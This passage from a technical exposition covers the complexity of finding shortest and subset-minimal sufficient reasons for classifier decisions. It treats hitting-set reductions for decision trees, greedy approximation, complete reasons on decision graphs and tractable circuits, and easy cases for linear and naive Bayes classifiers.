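In this example, counting sets that have no features in common doesn't give the true minimum. Any two of the three sets share a feature, so the count shows only that a reason needs at least one feature, although the smallest reason has two.

### A published version without selectors

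Capdevielle and Cifuentes give a construction that needs no selectors. Its features are the elements, and its instance again has all of them on. The classifier rejects exactly $m$ inputs, one for each set $C_i$, with the elements of $C_i$ off and all the others on. A set of features is sufficient exactly when every rejected input differs from the instance on at least one feature in the set, which means that the set contains an element of every $C_i$. So the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets, and no features need to be exchanged.

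Capdevielle and Cifuentes turn this classifier into a tree by adding a path for each rejected input, one at a time. The tree's size is at most proportional to the number of sets times the number of elements. For the three sets above, the tree tests $a$, $b$ and $c$ and outputs no if exactly one of them is on. When all three are on, any two of them form a shortest reason.

If we apply this to two-element sets, every contrastive set has two features. Finding a shortest reason is therefore hard even when changing two features is always enough to reverse the decision. The difficulty comes from how the contrastive sets overlap, even when all of them are small.

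### The original proof

Barceló and colleagues published the first hardness proof for trees, which starts from a problem about directed graphs. A dominating set is a set of vertices such that every vertex outside it has an incoming edge from a vertex inside it. Deciding whether there is a dominating set with at most $k$ vertices is NP-complete even for directed graphs without cycles.

In a graph without cycles, we can number the vertices $v_1, \dots, v_n$ so that every edge goes from a lower number to a higher one. The tree has one on/off feature per vertex and tests them in a chain from $v_n$ down to $v_1$. If every feature is on, the tree outputs yes. At the first feature $v_i$ that is off, the tree leaves the chain and tests the vertices that have an edge to $v_i$. It outputs yes if at least one of these is on, and no otherwise. The instance again has every feature on.

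The path to the $i$th leaf labeled "no" disagrees with the instance on $v_i$ and on every vertex with an edge to $v_i$. A set is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one of these vertices for every $i$, so the sufficient sets are the dominating sets.

For example, suppose a graph has four vertices and edges from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3, from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 4. The sets to hit are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. Vertex 1 has no incoming edge, so it is in every dominating set. It hits the first three sets, and any one of 2, 3 and 4 hits the last. The shortest reasons are therefore {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}.

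Barceló and colleagues use particular completions in their proof rather than hitting sets. Suppose a set of features is sufficient and does not contain $v_i$. Consider the completion that turns on every vertex numbered higher than $v_i$ and turns off all the other free ones. It leaves the chain at $v_i$, and because the set is sufficient, the tree must still output yes. So some vertex with an edge to $v_i$ is on. That vertex has a lower number than $v_i$, so it must belong to the set to be on. The set therefore dominates $v_i$.

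The proof needs a graph without cycles because a path in the tree must not require the same feature to be both on and off. When the tree leaves the chain at $v_i$, it has already tested all the higher-numbered vertices and found them on. If one of these had an edge to $v_i$, the path to the leaf labelled no would also require that vertex to be off, so no input could reach that leaf. The selectors avoid this problem without an ordering by keeping the features on the chain separate from those in the branches, but the proof then needs the exchange step.

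For decision trees, deciding whether an instance has a sufficient set of at most $k$ features is in NP, as we saw earlier. The problem is also NP-hard by the reduction, so it is NP-complete, as Barceló and colleagues proved.

### Hard to find, or too many to list

Finding one shortest reason and listing all the subset-minimal ones are both slow in the worst case, but for different causes. The list can simply be too long. Audemard and colleagues trained a decision tree on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and found an image whose classification has 482,185,073,664 subset-minimal reasons. A program that printed a million of them per second would need more than five days. No cleverness can avoid this, because the output itself is that long. (There is a compact formula called the complete reason that represents all of them at once.)

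A shortest reason is never longer than the instance, so it is quick to write down, and the difficulty is in finding it. A large number of reasons does not always make the search hard. The earlier majority example has hundreds of thousands of shortest reasons, but finding one is trivial.

It is also easier to prove that a sufficient set is subset-minimal than that it is shortest. To prove that it is subset-minimal, we can give, for each feature in the set, an input that agrees with the instance on the set's other features but gets a different decision. To prove that it is shortest, we have to rule out all smaller sets. For a set of k features, we can sometimes do this by finding k groups of features that don't overlap, where every sufficient set must include a feature from each group. But nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every tree. If one existed and could be checked in polynomial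 time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

Finding a subset-minimal reason is harder when we require it to contain particular features. We can easily steer the deletion algorithm away from unwanted features, as we saw, but Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some subset-minimal reason for a tree's decision contains all the features on a given list.

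For a list with just one feature $f$, there is a fast method. If a subset-minimal reason contains $f$, then some set $D_\ell$ must contain $f$ and no other feature of the reason, because otherwise $f$ could be removed. So for each set $D_\ell$ that contains $f$, we free all of its other features and check whether the rest of the instance is still sufficient. If it is, we run the deletion algorithm on the rest, which has to keep $f$ because no other remaining feature is in $D_\ell$.

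When the list has several features, we have to choose such a set for each of them, and the choices interfere because freeing the other features of one set may leave another set with nothing to hit it. Capdevielle and Cifuentes try all the combinations, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the list.

### How close can a fast algorithm get?

If we can't find a shortest reason quickly, we might settle for one that is nearly as short. The deletion algorithm gives no useful guarantee. In the example from the previous section, it can return $n-1$ features when one is enough. But the hitting-set view suggests a better method, the greedy algorithm:

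1. Write down the set $D_\ell$ for each leaf of another class.
2. Choose the feature that hits the most sets that we have not yet hit. Repeat until we have hit all of them.
3. Run the deletion algorithm on the chosen features, in case some have become superfluous.

In the example with $n-1$ features, the sets to hit are $\{x_1, x_2\}, \{x_1, x_3\}, \dots, \{x_1, x_n\}$. The greedy algorithm chooses $x_1$ first and stops, because $x_1$ is in every set.

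We can bound how far it is from the best answer in general. Let $k$ be the length of a shortest reason and $m \geq 2$ the number of sets. Suppose that $r$ sets are left at some point. The $k$ features of a shortest reason hit all $r$ of them between them, so at least one of these features hits at least $r/k$. The greedy algorithm chooses a feature that is at least as good, so at most $r(1 - 1/k)$ sets are left after its choice. After $t$ choices, the number of sets left is at most

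$$m \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^t < m\, e^{-t/k}$$

Once $t$ reaches $k \ln m$, this is below 1, so no sets are left. The greedy algorithm therefore returns at most $k \ln m$ features, rounded up. For a tree with 1,000 leaves of another class, this limit is about seven times the minimum.

This is a well-known result about set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. Hitting set is the same problem with the roles of sets and elements swapped. Here, the leaves of another class are the elements, and each feature stands for the set of leaves it rules out. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (2026) gives the standard guarantee in a slightly different form, as a factor of $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$ for $m$ leaves, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 leaves.

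The greedy algorithm can return a reason that is longer than the shortest one by a logarithmic factor. Suppose there are 14 sets to hit. The features $x$ and $y$ hit seven each, with no overlap, so $\{x, y\}$ is a shortest reason. Three other features, $p$, $q$ and $r$, hit eight, four and two sets, also without overlap, and each feature's sets are split evenly between those $x$ hits and those $y$ hits. The greedy algorithm picks $p$, then $q$, then $r$, because each hits more of the remaining sets than $x$ or $y$ does. The selector construction gives a tree with this pattern.

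The greedy algorithm first chooses $p$, which hits eight sets, while $x$ and $y$ hit seven each. Then $x$ and $y$ each hit three of the remaining sets, so it chooses $q$, which hits four. Finally, it chooses $r$, which hits the last two, because $x$ and $y$ would hit one each. It ends with three features instead of two, and the last step can't remove any of them. We can extend the pattern with a feature that hits 16 sets, another that hits 32, and so on. Each of these adds one feature to the greedy answer, while two features are still enough.

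No other fast algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results* (2021) states that no polynomial-time algorithm for set cover can guarantee an approximation factor of $c \ln m$ for any constant $c$ below 1, if P differs from NP. *On Polynomial time Constructions of Minimum Height Decision Tree* (2018) credits this bound to Dinur and Steurer.

The bound carries over to trees because our reduction preserves sizes. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm always found a sufficient set at most $\alpha$ times as large as the smallest. Given any sets $C_1, \dots, C_m$, we could build the tree with the selectors, run the algorithm on it and replace any selectors in its output with elements to get a hitting set at most $\alpha$ times as large as the smallest. The tree has exactly $m$ leaves labeled no, so $\alpha$ can't be $c \ln m$ with $c$ below 1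 unless P = NP. The greedy guarantee therefore nearly matches the lower bound.

If a reason may fail for some completions, the limit on approximation is much worse than a factor of $\ln m$. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, Kozachinskiy (2023) shows in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* that a fast algorithm then can't even distinguish trees where very few features are enough from trees where almost all are necessary.

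We can improve on the logarithmic factor when all the contrastive sets are small. Suppose none has more than $d$ features. While some contrastive set shares no feature with the reason built so far, we add all of that set's features to the reason. The sets we add share no features with each other, so a shortest reason needs a different feature from each, and we add at most $d$ features per set. Our reason is therefore at most $d$ times as long as the shortest, or at most twice as long when every contrastive set has two features, as in the hard cases above.

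For many trees, though, the logarithmic guarantee has limited use. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has depth ten, so the instance's path has at most ten features. If the shortest reason has two, the path is already within a factor of five, which is better than the greedy algorithm guarantees. The guarantee matters more for deep, lopsided trees like those in the hardness proofs, where a path can contain almost every feature. When the tree is shallow or the shortest reason has only a few features, exact search may also be feasible, and solvers for MaxSAT, an optimization version of Boolean satisfiability, can be applied directly to the hitting-set problem.

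## What do decision graphs and tractable circuits make easy, and what do they leave hard?

Decision trees can repeat the same tests many times because their branches never merge. For example, a classifier might take 20 pairs of on/off features and output yes if both features of at least one pair are on. If the first pair fails, a tree that tests the pairs in order moves on to the second pair whichever feature was off, but it needs a separate copy of the remaining tests for each case. A decision graph lets both branches lead to the same node, so it needs only 40 tests.

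Any decision tree for this classifier is much larger. When every feature is on, reversing the decision requires turning off one feature in each of the 20 pairs, so there are $2^{20}$ contrastive sets. A tree has at most one contrastive set per leaf of another class, so it needs at least 1,048,576 leaves labeled no.

Such a compact representation doesn't make subset-minimal reasons harder to compute, as long as the graph satisfies a condition on repeated tests.

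### Graphs, diagrams and circuits

A decision graph has the test-once property if no path tests the same feature twice. This is too strict for numeric features. In an example from Darwiche and Ji, one path of a tree for classifying irises tests whether the petal width is at most 0.6, then at most 1.7, and later at most 1.5. They use a weak test-once property, under which a path may test a feature again if the new test splits exactly the values left by the previous test. The three thresholds divide petal width into four ranges. The first test separates one range from the other three, the next splits those three into two and one, and the last splits the remaining two. For yes/no features, the two properties are the same.

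Without such a condition, even checking whether a set is sufficient would be hard. Suppose a Boolean formula consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. A graph can test the clauses in order, moving to the next clause as soon as a condition holds. It answers no if a clause fails and yes if all of them hold. This graph is about the same size as the formula. The empty set is sufficient for the answer no exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, so a fast sufficiency check would solve Boolean satisfiability quickly. The graph can be this small because it may contain contradictory paths, which require a feature to be on in one clause and off in another. We can prune such paths from a tree, but in a graph their nodes may also lie on consistent paths.

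Several well-known representations are decision graphs with extra restrictions. Others are circuits built from AND and OR gates, with negation only at the inputs.

| Representation | Restriction | Special case of |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) | a decision graph with two classes and yes/no features, which every path tests in the same order | FBDD, SDD |
| Free binary decision diagram (FBDD) | as above, but different paths may use different orders, and no path tests a feature twice | decision graph, Decision-DNNF |
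| Sentential decision diagram (SDD) | branches on formulas instead of single features | d-DNNF |
| Decision-DNNF | a circuit whose AND gates have inputs with no shared features, and whose OR gates each branch on one feature | d-DNNF |
| d-DNNF | a circuit whose AND gates have inputs with no shared features, and whose OR gates never have two true inputs at once | |

An SDD might branch on whether "$x$ and $y$", "$x$ but not $y$" or "not $x$" holds. For some functions, the smallest SDD is exponentially smaller than the smallest OBDD. Neither the class of SDDs nor the class of FBDDs contains the other, and Darwiche and Ji cite results showing that neither is always more compact.

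People usually learn decision trees from data, but they obtain OBDDs and SDDs by compiling, or translating, another classifier, such as a Bayesian network, a random forest or some kinds of neural network. The largest graph in Darwiche and Ji's experiments came from a Bayesian network and has 46 features and about 3.7 million nodes. A polynomial-time algorithm for graphs or circuits is fast only relative to the size of the graph or circuit, and it doesn't make compilation any easier. Huang and colleagues argue that if one needs only a few explanations, compiling a classifier into an ordered diagram is less likely to scale than working directly on a graph one already has.

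### One formula for all the reasons

A decision can have billions of subset-minimal reasons, so we need a way to work with them without listing them. Darwiche and Hirth proposed the complete reason in 2020. It is the formula we get by joining all the subset-minimal reasons with OR. For the rejected applicant, it is

$$(\text{essay} \land \text{interview}) \lor (\text{SAT} \land \text{GPA} \land \text{interview})$$

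Each name here stands for the applicant's own value, so "essay" is true of anyone who failed the essay and "GPA" is true of anyone with a medium GPA. We can rewrite the formula as

$$\text{interview} \land (\text{SAT} \lor \text{essay}) \land (\text{GPA} \lor \text{essay})$$

The first version shows the subset-minimal reasons, and the second shows the contrastive sets. Darwiche and Hirth prove that the subset-minimal reasons are exactly the prime implicants of the complete reason. Darwiche and Ji prove that the contrastive sets are exactly the smallest ORs of feature values that follow from the complete reason.

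An input satisfies the complete reason if the values it shares with the instance are sufficient for the decision. Some inputs get the same decision without satisfying it. For example, the second applicant from the first section shares only the low SAT score and the failed interview with the original applicant. Those two values aren't sufficient for rejection, so the classifier rejects the two applicants for different reasons.

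To compute the complete reason, we can start from a formula $\Delta$ that is true of all inputs with the instance's class. In 2021, Darwiche and Marquis introduced an operation called universal literal quantification for this. If $z$ is a yes/no feature that is on in the instance, the operation gives

$$\forall z \cdot \Delta = (\Delta \mid z) \land \big(z \lor (\Delta \mid \neg z)\big)$$

Here $\Delta \mid z$ is the formula $\Delta$ with $z$ set to on, and $\Delta \mid \neg z$ is $\Delta$ with $z$ set to off. An input satisfies the result if $\Delta$ holds with $z$ on, and either the input has $z$ on or $\Delta$ also holds with $z$ off. So an input's class may depend on $z$ being on, but not on $z$ being off. Applying the operation to every value in the instance, in any order, gives the complete reason.

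For example, suppose a classifier looks at $x$ if $z$ is on and at $y$ if $z$ is off:

$$\Delta = (z \land x) \lor (\neg z \land y)$$

Let all three features be on. Then $\Delta \mid z$ is $x$ and $\Delta \mid \neg z$ is $y$, so quantifying $z$ gives $x \land (z \lor y)$. Quantifying $x$ and $y$ leaves this formula unchanged, so the subset-minimal reasons are $\{x, z\}$ and $\{x, y\}$. The reason $\{x, y\}$ is easy to overlook because the two terms of $\Delta$ fully describe the classifier without it. Darwiche and Hirth point out that the original algorithm by Shih and colleagues can miss such reasons.

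The operation uses $\Delta$ twice, so repeating it for 40 features could double the formula 40 times. But we can apply it separately to the inputs of any AND gate, and also to the inputs of an OR gate if they have no features in common, which is true of every OR gate in an ∨-decomposable formula. With yes/no features, we can then go straight to the circuit's inputs and replace every value that disagrees with the instance by "false", which takes linear time.

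### Reading the complete reason off a graph

For decision graphs, Darwiche and Ji give a formula that we can write down directly. Let $v$ be a node of the graph, and let $\top$ and $\bot$ stand for true and false. Then

$$\Gamma(v) = \begin{cases} \top & \text{if } v \text{ is a leaf with the instance's class} \\ \bot & \text{if } v \text{ is a leaf with another class} \\ \bigwedge_j \big(\Gamma(v_j) \lor \ell_j\big) & \text{if } v \text{ has edges to } v_1, v_2, \dots \end{cases}$$

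If the instance's value belongs to a different edge out of $v$, then $\ell_j$ is that value. Otherwise, $\ell_j$ is $\bot$. The complete reason is $\Gamma$ at the root.

$\Gamma(v)$ is a condition for $v$ to be safe, meaning that no input that reaches $v$ can end in another class. For every edge out of $v$, either the node it leads to must be safe, or we must have closed the edge by fixing the feature at the instance's value. We cannot close an edge that the instance would take, so $\ell_j$ is $\bot$ there.

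This is how the admissions graph works:

- The root tests the SAT score. It sends applicants with at least 1450 to the essay node and everyone else to the GPA node.
- The GPA node sends a high GPA to the essay node and a medium one to the interview node, and rejects a low one.
- The essay node admits those who passed and sends the others to the interview node.
- The interview node admits those who passed and rejects the others.

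We can build the complete reason for our applicant from the bottom up:

| Node | $\Gamma$ from the definition | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | $(\bot \lor \text{interview}) \land (\top \lor \bot)$ | $\text{interview}$ |
| Essay | $(\bot \lor \text{essay}) \land (\Gamma(\text{Interview}) \lor \bot)$ | $\text{essay} \land \text{interview}$ |
| GPA | $(\Gamma(\text{Essay}) \lor \text{GPA}) \land (\Gamma(\text{Interview}) \lor \bot) \land (\top \lor \text{GPA})$ | $\text{interview} \land (\text{GPA} \lor \text{essay})$ |
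| SAT | $(\Gamma(\text{Essay}) \lor \text{SAT}) \land (\Gamma(\text{GPA}) \lor \bot)$ | $\text{interview} \land (\text{SAT} \lor \text{essay}) \land (\text{GPA} \lor \text{essay})$ |

The last row is the formula we had before.

The resulting circuit is monotone because each feature appears only with the instance's value and is never negated. It is also ∨-decomposable, because once a path follows an edge without the instance's value for a feature, that feature does not appear in the circuit further down. If the path tests the feature again, none of the edges there has the instance's value, so every $\ell_j$ there is $\bot$. The circuit's size is linear in the size of the graph, with one AND gate per node and one OR gate per edge. Gates share an input where branches of the graph merge, so nothing needs copying.

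Multiplying the formula out gives one condition for each path to a leaf of another class. Each condition lists the features on which its path disagrees with the instance. In a tree, these conditions are the sets $D_\ell$ from the last section. A graph can have exponentially many such paths, but the circuit stays small. For the classifier with 20 pairs, 40 AND gates and 80 OR gates represent more than a million contrastive sets.

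The same approach works for SDDs after an extra step, because an SDD is ∧-decomposable but not ∨-decomposable. We first compute an SDD for the opposite class, which takes linear time. We then negate it by swapping AND with OR and flipping every literal, which gives an ∨-decomposable formula for the original class. Finally, we replace the literals that disagree with the instance by "false", as before.

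Nobody knows how to negate a Decision-DNNF efficiently, so Darwiche and Hirth assume that we have a separate Decision-DNNF for each class. Every OR gate in such a circuit has the form $(x \land \mu) \lor (\neg x \land \nu)$. They add $\mu \land \nu$ as a third input to each gate before replacing the literals that disagree with the instance by "false". For example, suppose the classifier is $(z \land x) \lor (\neg z \land y)$ and the instance makes $x$, $y$ and $z$ all true. Without the third input, replacing $\neg z$ by "false" would leave only $z \land x$, and we would lose the reason $\{x, y\}$. Adding $x \land y$ first preserves both $\{x, z\}$ and $\{x, y\}$. The resulting circuit is monotone and takes linear time to build, but it need not be ∨-decomposable, because $\mu$ and $\nu$ can share features.

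### Checking a set and finding a subset-minimal reason

Once we have the complete reason as a monotone circuit, we can check whether a set of features is sufficient by setting those features to true and the others to false. The set is sufficient if the circuit outputs true. For example, {SAT, GPA, interview} is sufficient because it makes all three parts of the applicant's formula true. Removing GPA makes $\text{GPA} \lor \text{essay}$ false, so {SAT, interview} is not sufficient.

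If we have the graph, we can search it for an open path to a leaf of another class as we would a tree, so we don't need the formula. The test-once property guarantees that each path we find has an input that follows it. Huang and colleagues use this search inside the deletion algorithm and prove that the algorithm finds a subset-minimal reason in polynomial time for every decision graph with this property, including OBDDs and similar graphs with many-valued features.

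Darwiche and Hirth credit another 2021 paper from the same group, on knowledge compilation languages, with extending this to tractable circuits. For a d-DNNF, we can check sufficiency by computing the fraction of completions that get a yes. We give each free feature the fraction 1/2 and each fixed feature 1 or 0. We can multiply the fractions at an AND gate because its inputs share no features, and add them at an OR gate because no two of its inputs are ever true together. The fixed features are sufficient for a yes if the final fraction is 1, and for a no if it is 0.

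For example, we can write the classifier "$x_1$, or both $x_2$ and $x_3$" as the d-DNNF $x_1 \lor (\neg x_1 \land x_2 \land x_3)$. If we fix only $x_1$ to on, the fraction is $1 + 0 = 1$, so $\{x_1\}$ is sufficient. If we fix only $x_2$ to on, the fraction is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$, so $\{x_2\}$ is not sufficient. This method needs only one circuit for instances of either class.

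A fast sufficiency check can also detect bias. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender, could reverse it. A decision is therefore biased exactly when the unprotected features together are not sufficient for it, which a single check can determine. In their example, a college considers whether applicants come from a rich hometown, a protected feature. One applicant, Robin, has five subset-minimal reasons for being admitted. Two of them don't include her hometown, so the decision on her is not biased. The other three do, and Darwiche and Hirth prove that this can happen only if the classifier makes a biased decision about another applicant.

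It is easy to check whether any subset-minimal reason for a tree's decision contains a given feature, because we can go through the sets $D_\ell$ one at a time. A graph may have too many paths for that, and Huang and colleagues show only that the question is in NP for graphs.

### Finding the shortest contrastive sets

A shortest contrastive set gives the smallest number of features that one must change to get a different decision. For a graph, we can find this number without listing the contrastive sets. Darwiche and Ji show that we can compute it gate by gate on any monotone, ∨-decomposable formula:

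- A single feature has length 1, $\bot$ has length 0 and $\top$ has length $\infty$.
- At an OR gate, add the lengths of the inputs.
- At an AND gate, take the smallest length among the inputs.

To reverse the decision, we have to make the complete reason false. An AND gate becomes false as soon as one input does, so we choose the input that needs the fewest feature changes. An OR gate becomes false only when all its inputs do. Because these inputs have no features in common, no single change can help make two of them false, so the minimum number of changes for the gate is the sum of the minimums for its inputs.

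In the applicant's formula, the part "interview" has length 1 and each of the two OR gates has length 2. The minimum is 1, so changing one feature is enough.

On the graph, this calculation finds the shortest path to a leaf of another class. An edge has length 1 if its feature value differs from the instance's and 0 otherwise. The test-once property ensures that no feature is counted twice along a path.

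To list all the shortest contrastive sets, we go through the circuit again. At each AND gate, we keep only the sets from the inputs with the minimum length. At each OR gate, we combine one set from each input in every possible way. For the applicant, this leaves only {interview}. For the classifier with 20 pairs, the number of sets doubles with each pair, giving all 1,048,576.

If there are $M$ shortest contrastive sets and the circuit has $E$ edges, this takes $O(M \cdot E)$ steps. Once we ignore the longer inputs, no list at any gate can be longer than the final one, because combining lists at an OR gate multiplies their lengths, and the merged list at an AND gate is at least as long as each list that went into it. The method also never has to check whether one set contains another, because all the sets collected at an AND gate have the same size. For a decision tree of size $|T|$, $M$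 is at most the number $L$ of leaves of another class, so the bound is $O(|T| \cdot L)$.

When a classifier has more than two classes, we may want the smallest change that leads to a particular class. A declined loan applicant probably wants an approval rather than a referral to another department. Darwiche and Ji handle this by putting $\bot$ only at the leaves of the desired class and $\top$ at all other leaves. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

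### Why the same rule fails for shortest reasons

A sufficient set has to make the complete reason true instead of false, so we can try swapping the roles of the gates. We take the minimum of the input lengths at an OR gate, because one true input makes it true, and add them at an AND gate, because all its inputs must be true. A feature still has length 1, but $\top$ now has length 0 and $\bot$ has length $\infty$.

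Here are both calculations for the rejected applicant, using the unsimplified formulas from the graph:

| Node | Shortest contrastive set | Swapped rule for sufficient sets | True length of shortest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Essay | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPA | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SAT | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The swapped rule goes wrong at the root because it counts the same features twice. The formula there is the AND of $\Gamma(\text{Essay}) \lor \text{SAT}$ and $\Gamma(\text{GPA})$. Satisfying $\Gamma(\text{GPA})$ takes two features. For the other part, the rule picks the SAT score because it is one feature, while the essay and the interview are two. But if we use the essay and the interview to satisfy $\Gamma(\text{GPA})$, they also satisfy the other part, and we need no more features.

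The error can be much larger. For the classifier that answers yes if $x_1$ is on or if $x_2, \dots, x_n$ all are, the graph that tests $x_1$ last gives the complete reason

$$(x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_1 \lor x_3) \land \dots \land (x_1 \lor x_n)$$

when all the features are on. The swapped rule gives $n - 1$, although $x_1$ alone is enough.

Taking the largest length at an AND gate instead of the sum doesn't work either, because it assumes that the inputs overlap as much as possible. The truth lies somewhere between the largest length and the sum. In the earlier example with the sets $\{a, b\}$, $\{b, c\}$ and $\{a, c\}$, each of the three sets needs one feature, so these bounds are 1 and 3. The right answer is 2. To find it, we have to know which features the parts have in common, and the length of each part doesn't tell us that. We could keep all the sufficient sets for each part instead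 of just a length, but there can be exponentially many. (If the AND gates have inputs that share no features, adding is correct.)

On the graph, finding a shortest contrastive set means finding one open path to a leaf of another class, while finding a shortest reason means blocking every such path. Blocking all paths in a network with the fewest cuts is the minimum cut problem, which has fast algorithms, so this alone doesn't make the problem hard. If each feature labels only one node, we can use those algorithms to find a shortest reason. This is true of the admissions graph, where fixing the essay and the interview blocks every path to admission with the fewest features.

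An ordinary minimum cut may not find a shortest sufficient reason when several nodes test the same feature. Fixing that feature closes edges in different parts of the graph but adds only one feature to the reason, while the cut counts each edge separately. The hard trees in the last section have this structure, since each element appears in the branch of every set that contains it.

### Hardness for OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs

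Darwiche and Ji conclude from the hardness for trees that finding a shortest reason is also hard for the whole class of monotone, ∨-decomposable formulas. The hardness for trees also extends to FBDDs, since a tree whose paths test each yes/no feature at most once is an FBDD. It doesn't immediately extend to OBDDs, because an OBDD must test features in the same order on every path, and a tree need not. That restriction makes several other problems easier, so it could conceivably help here.

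But it doesn't, because the tree with selectors from the last section already has a fixed order, or can be given one. Every path first tests some of the selectors $s_1, s_2, \dots$ in that order, and then the elements of one set. If we number the elements and always test them from the lowest number to the highest, all paths follow the same order:

$$s_1, s_2, \dots, s_m, \quad \text{then the elements}$$

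Paths in the tree may skip features, which an OBDD allows, so the tree is an OBDD without merged branches. Merging its identical parts would make it smaller without changing the classifier or its shortest reasons. Finding a shortest reason for this tree solves the hitting set problem, so finding shortest reasons for OBDDs is NP-hard.

The tree in Barceló and colleagues' original proof leads to the same conclusion, because once a path leaves the tree's chain, it tests only lower-numbered vertices. If it tests them in descending order, as the chain does, every path follows the same order.

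The hardness result also applies to the more general representations. An OBDD is a special case of an SDD, and we can convert it in linear time into a Decision-DNNF, which is also a d-DNNF. A fast algorithm for shortest reasons on any of these would therefore give one for OBDDs. The problem is no harder than NP-complete for all of these representations, because we can check sufficiency in polynomial time.

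The limits on approximation carry over too, because the trees with selectors that establish them are OBDDs.

The greedy algorithm also gives a weaker guarantee for graphs than for trees. It still runs in polynomial time, even if there are too many paths to list. Each step only requires counting the paths to leaves of another class that would stay open if we fixed a given feature, which we can do node by node. But the guarantee depends on the logarithm of the number of paths, and a graph can have exponentially many. With 20 pairs of features, all of them on, the guarantee is a factor of about 14. With 100 pairs, it is about 69. The shortest reason in that case has two features, so the greedy algorithm could return well over 100 of the 200 features and still meet the guarantee.

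## For which classifiers can a shortest reason be found in polynomial time?

Finding a shortest reason is hard for decision trees and decision graphs because we can encode any hitting set problem in one. Some other classifiers are too restricted to encode every hitting set problem, and a simple method finds a shortest reason for them.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are on, and answers yes if the total reaches a threshold. For example, suppose a classifier has four features with weights 5, 3, −2 and 1, and a threshold of 4. In our instance, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ are on and $x_3$ is off. The total is $5 + 3 + 1 = 9$, so the answer is yes.

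Freeing a feature may lower the score. Turning off $x_1$ lowers it by 5 points, and turning on $x_3$ lowers it by 2. Barceló and colleagues call this drop the feature's importance. It is the weight if the feature is on and minus the weight if it is off, so here the importances are 5, 3, 2 and 1. (Freeing a feature with negative importance can't lower the score, since changing it would only raise the score.) The score is 5 points above the threshold, so we can free any set of features whose importances add up to at most 5.

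| Features kept | Lowest possible score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3 | no |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 6 | yes |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 5 | yes |
| $x_1, x_4$ | 4 | yes |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 3 | no |
| $x_2, x_3, x_4$ | 4 | yes |

No single feature is sufficient, because fixing even the most important one lets the score fall to 3. So $\{x_1, x_2\}$ is a shortest reason, tied with two others. The three-feature set $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$ is not a shortest reason, but it is subset-minimal, since dropping any feature lets the score fall below 4.

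To find a shortest reason, we keep the most important feature, then the next most important, and so on until the score can no longer fall below the threshold. To see why this works, suppose some set of $k$ features is sufficient but does not consist of the $k$ most important ones. We can swap one of its features for one of the top $k$ that it lacks, which is at least as important. The lowest possible score does not go down, so the set stays sufficient. Repeating this gives us the $k$ most important features. So if any set of $k$ features is sufficient, the top $k$ are, and Barceló and colleagues need to check only that set to decide whether $k$ features are enough. If the classifier's decision is no, we do the same with the signs reversed.

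The hardness proof for trees also used an exchange, but only to replace selectors. We can rank all the features in a linear classifier, but we could not rank one element above another in that proof, because each hit sets that the other missed.

We can also use this ranking in the deletion algorithm. For any classifier, some order of deletion leads to a shortest reason, but usually we don't know which. For a linear classifier, we try deleting the least important features first. In the example, this deletes $x_4$ and $x_3$ and keeps the other two, whereas starting with $x_1$ leads to the reason with three features.

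A subset-minimal reason can be much larger than the shortest reason even when the shortest is easy to find. Consider the classifier that answers yes if $x_1$ is on or if $x_2, \dots, x_n$ are all on. It is linear, with weight $n-1$ on $x_1$, weight 1 on every other feature, and threshold $n-1$. When every feature is on, its subset-minimal reasons have 1 and $n-1$ features, which is the largest ratio possible. The greedy method finds the shorter one because it picks $x_1$ first and then stops.

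The method depends on every feature counting equally toward the length of a reason. If a user instead assigns a penalty to each feature, as in the preference schemes described earlier, we have to find the features with the lowest total penalty whose total importance is large enough. This is the minimization version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, though some algorithms are fast when the numbers are small integers. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* points out that finding a shortest reason also looks like a knapsack problem, and is easy only because every penalty equals 1.

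Barceló and colleagues asked whether complexity theory supports the common belief that some models are more interpretable than others. Shortest reasons are easier to compute for linear classifiers than for trees. But counting the completions of a partial instance that a model classifies as positive takes polynomial time for trees and FBDDs, while for linear classifiers it is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Checking sufficiency is still easy for a linear classifier, because we only need to look at the completion with the worst score. So neither model is easier to explain in every respect, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability.

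### Naive Bayes

A naive Bayes classifier multiplies each class's prior probability by the probability of each feature's value within that class, then picks the class with the largest product. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. With two classes, the difference between the sums is a score to which each feature value adds a fixed amount, as in a linear classifier.

*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* uses this to find a shortest reason in time proportional to $n \log n$, the time needed to sort the features. Features may have more than two values, or be numbers between fixed bounds. A feature's importance is then the amount its value in the instance adds to the score, minus the smallest amount any of its possible values could add.

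The paper's example is a classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from which of four stations they like. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 or 4.

| | Young | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the class | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Likes station 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Does not like station 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Likes station 3 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Does not like station 4 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

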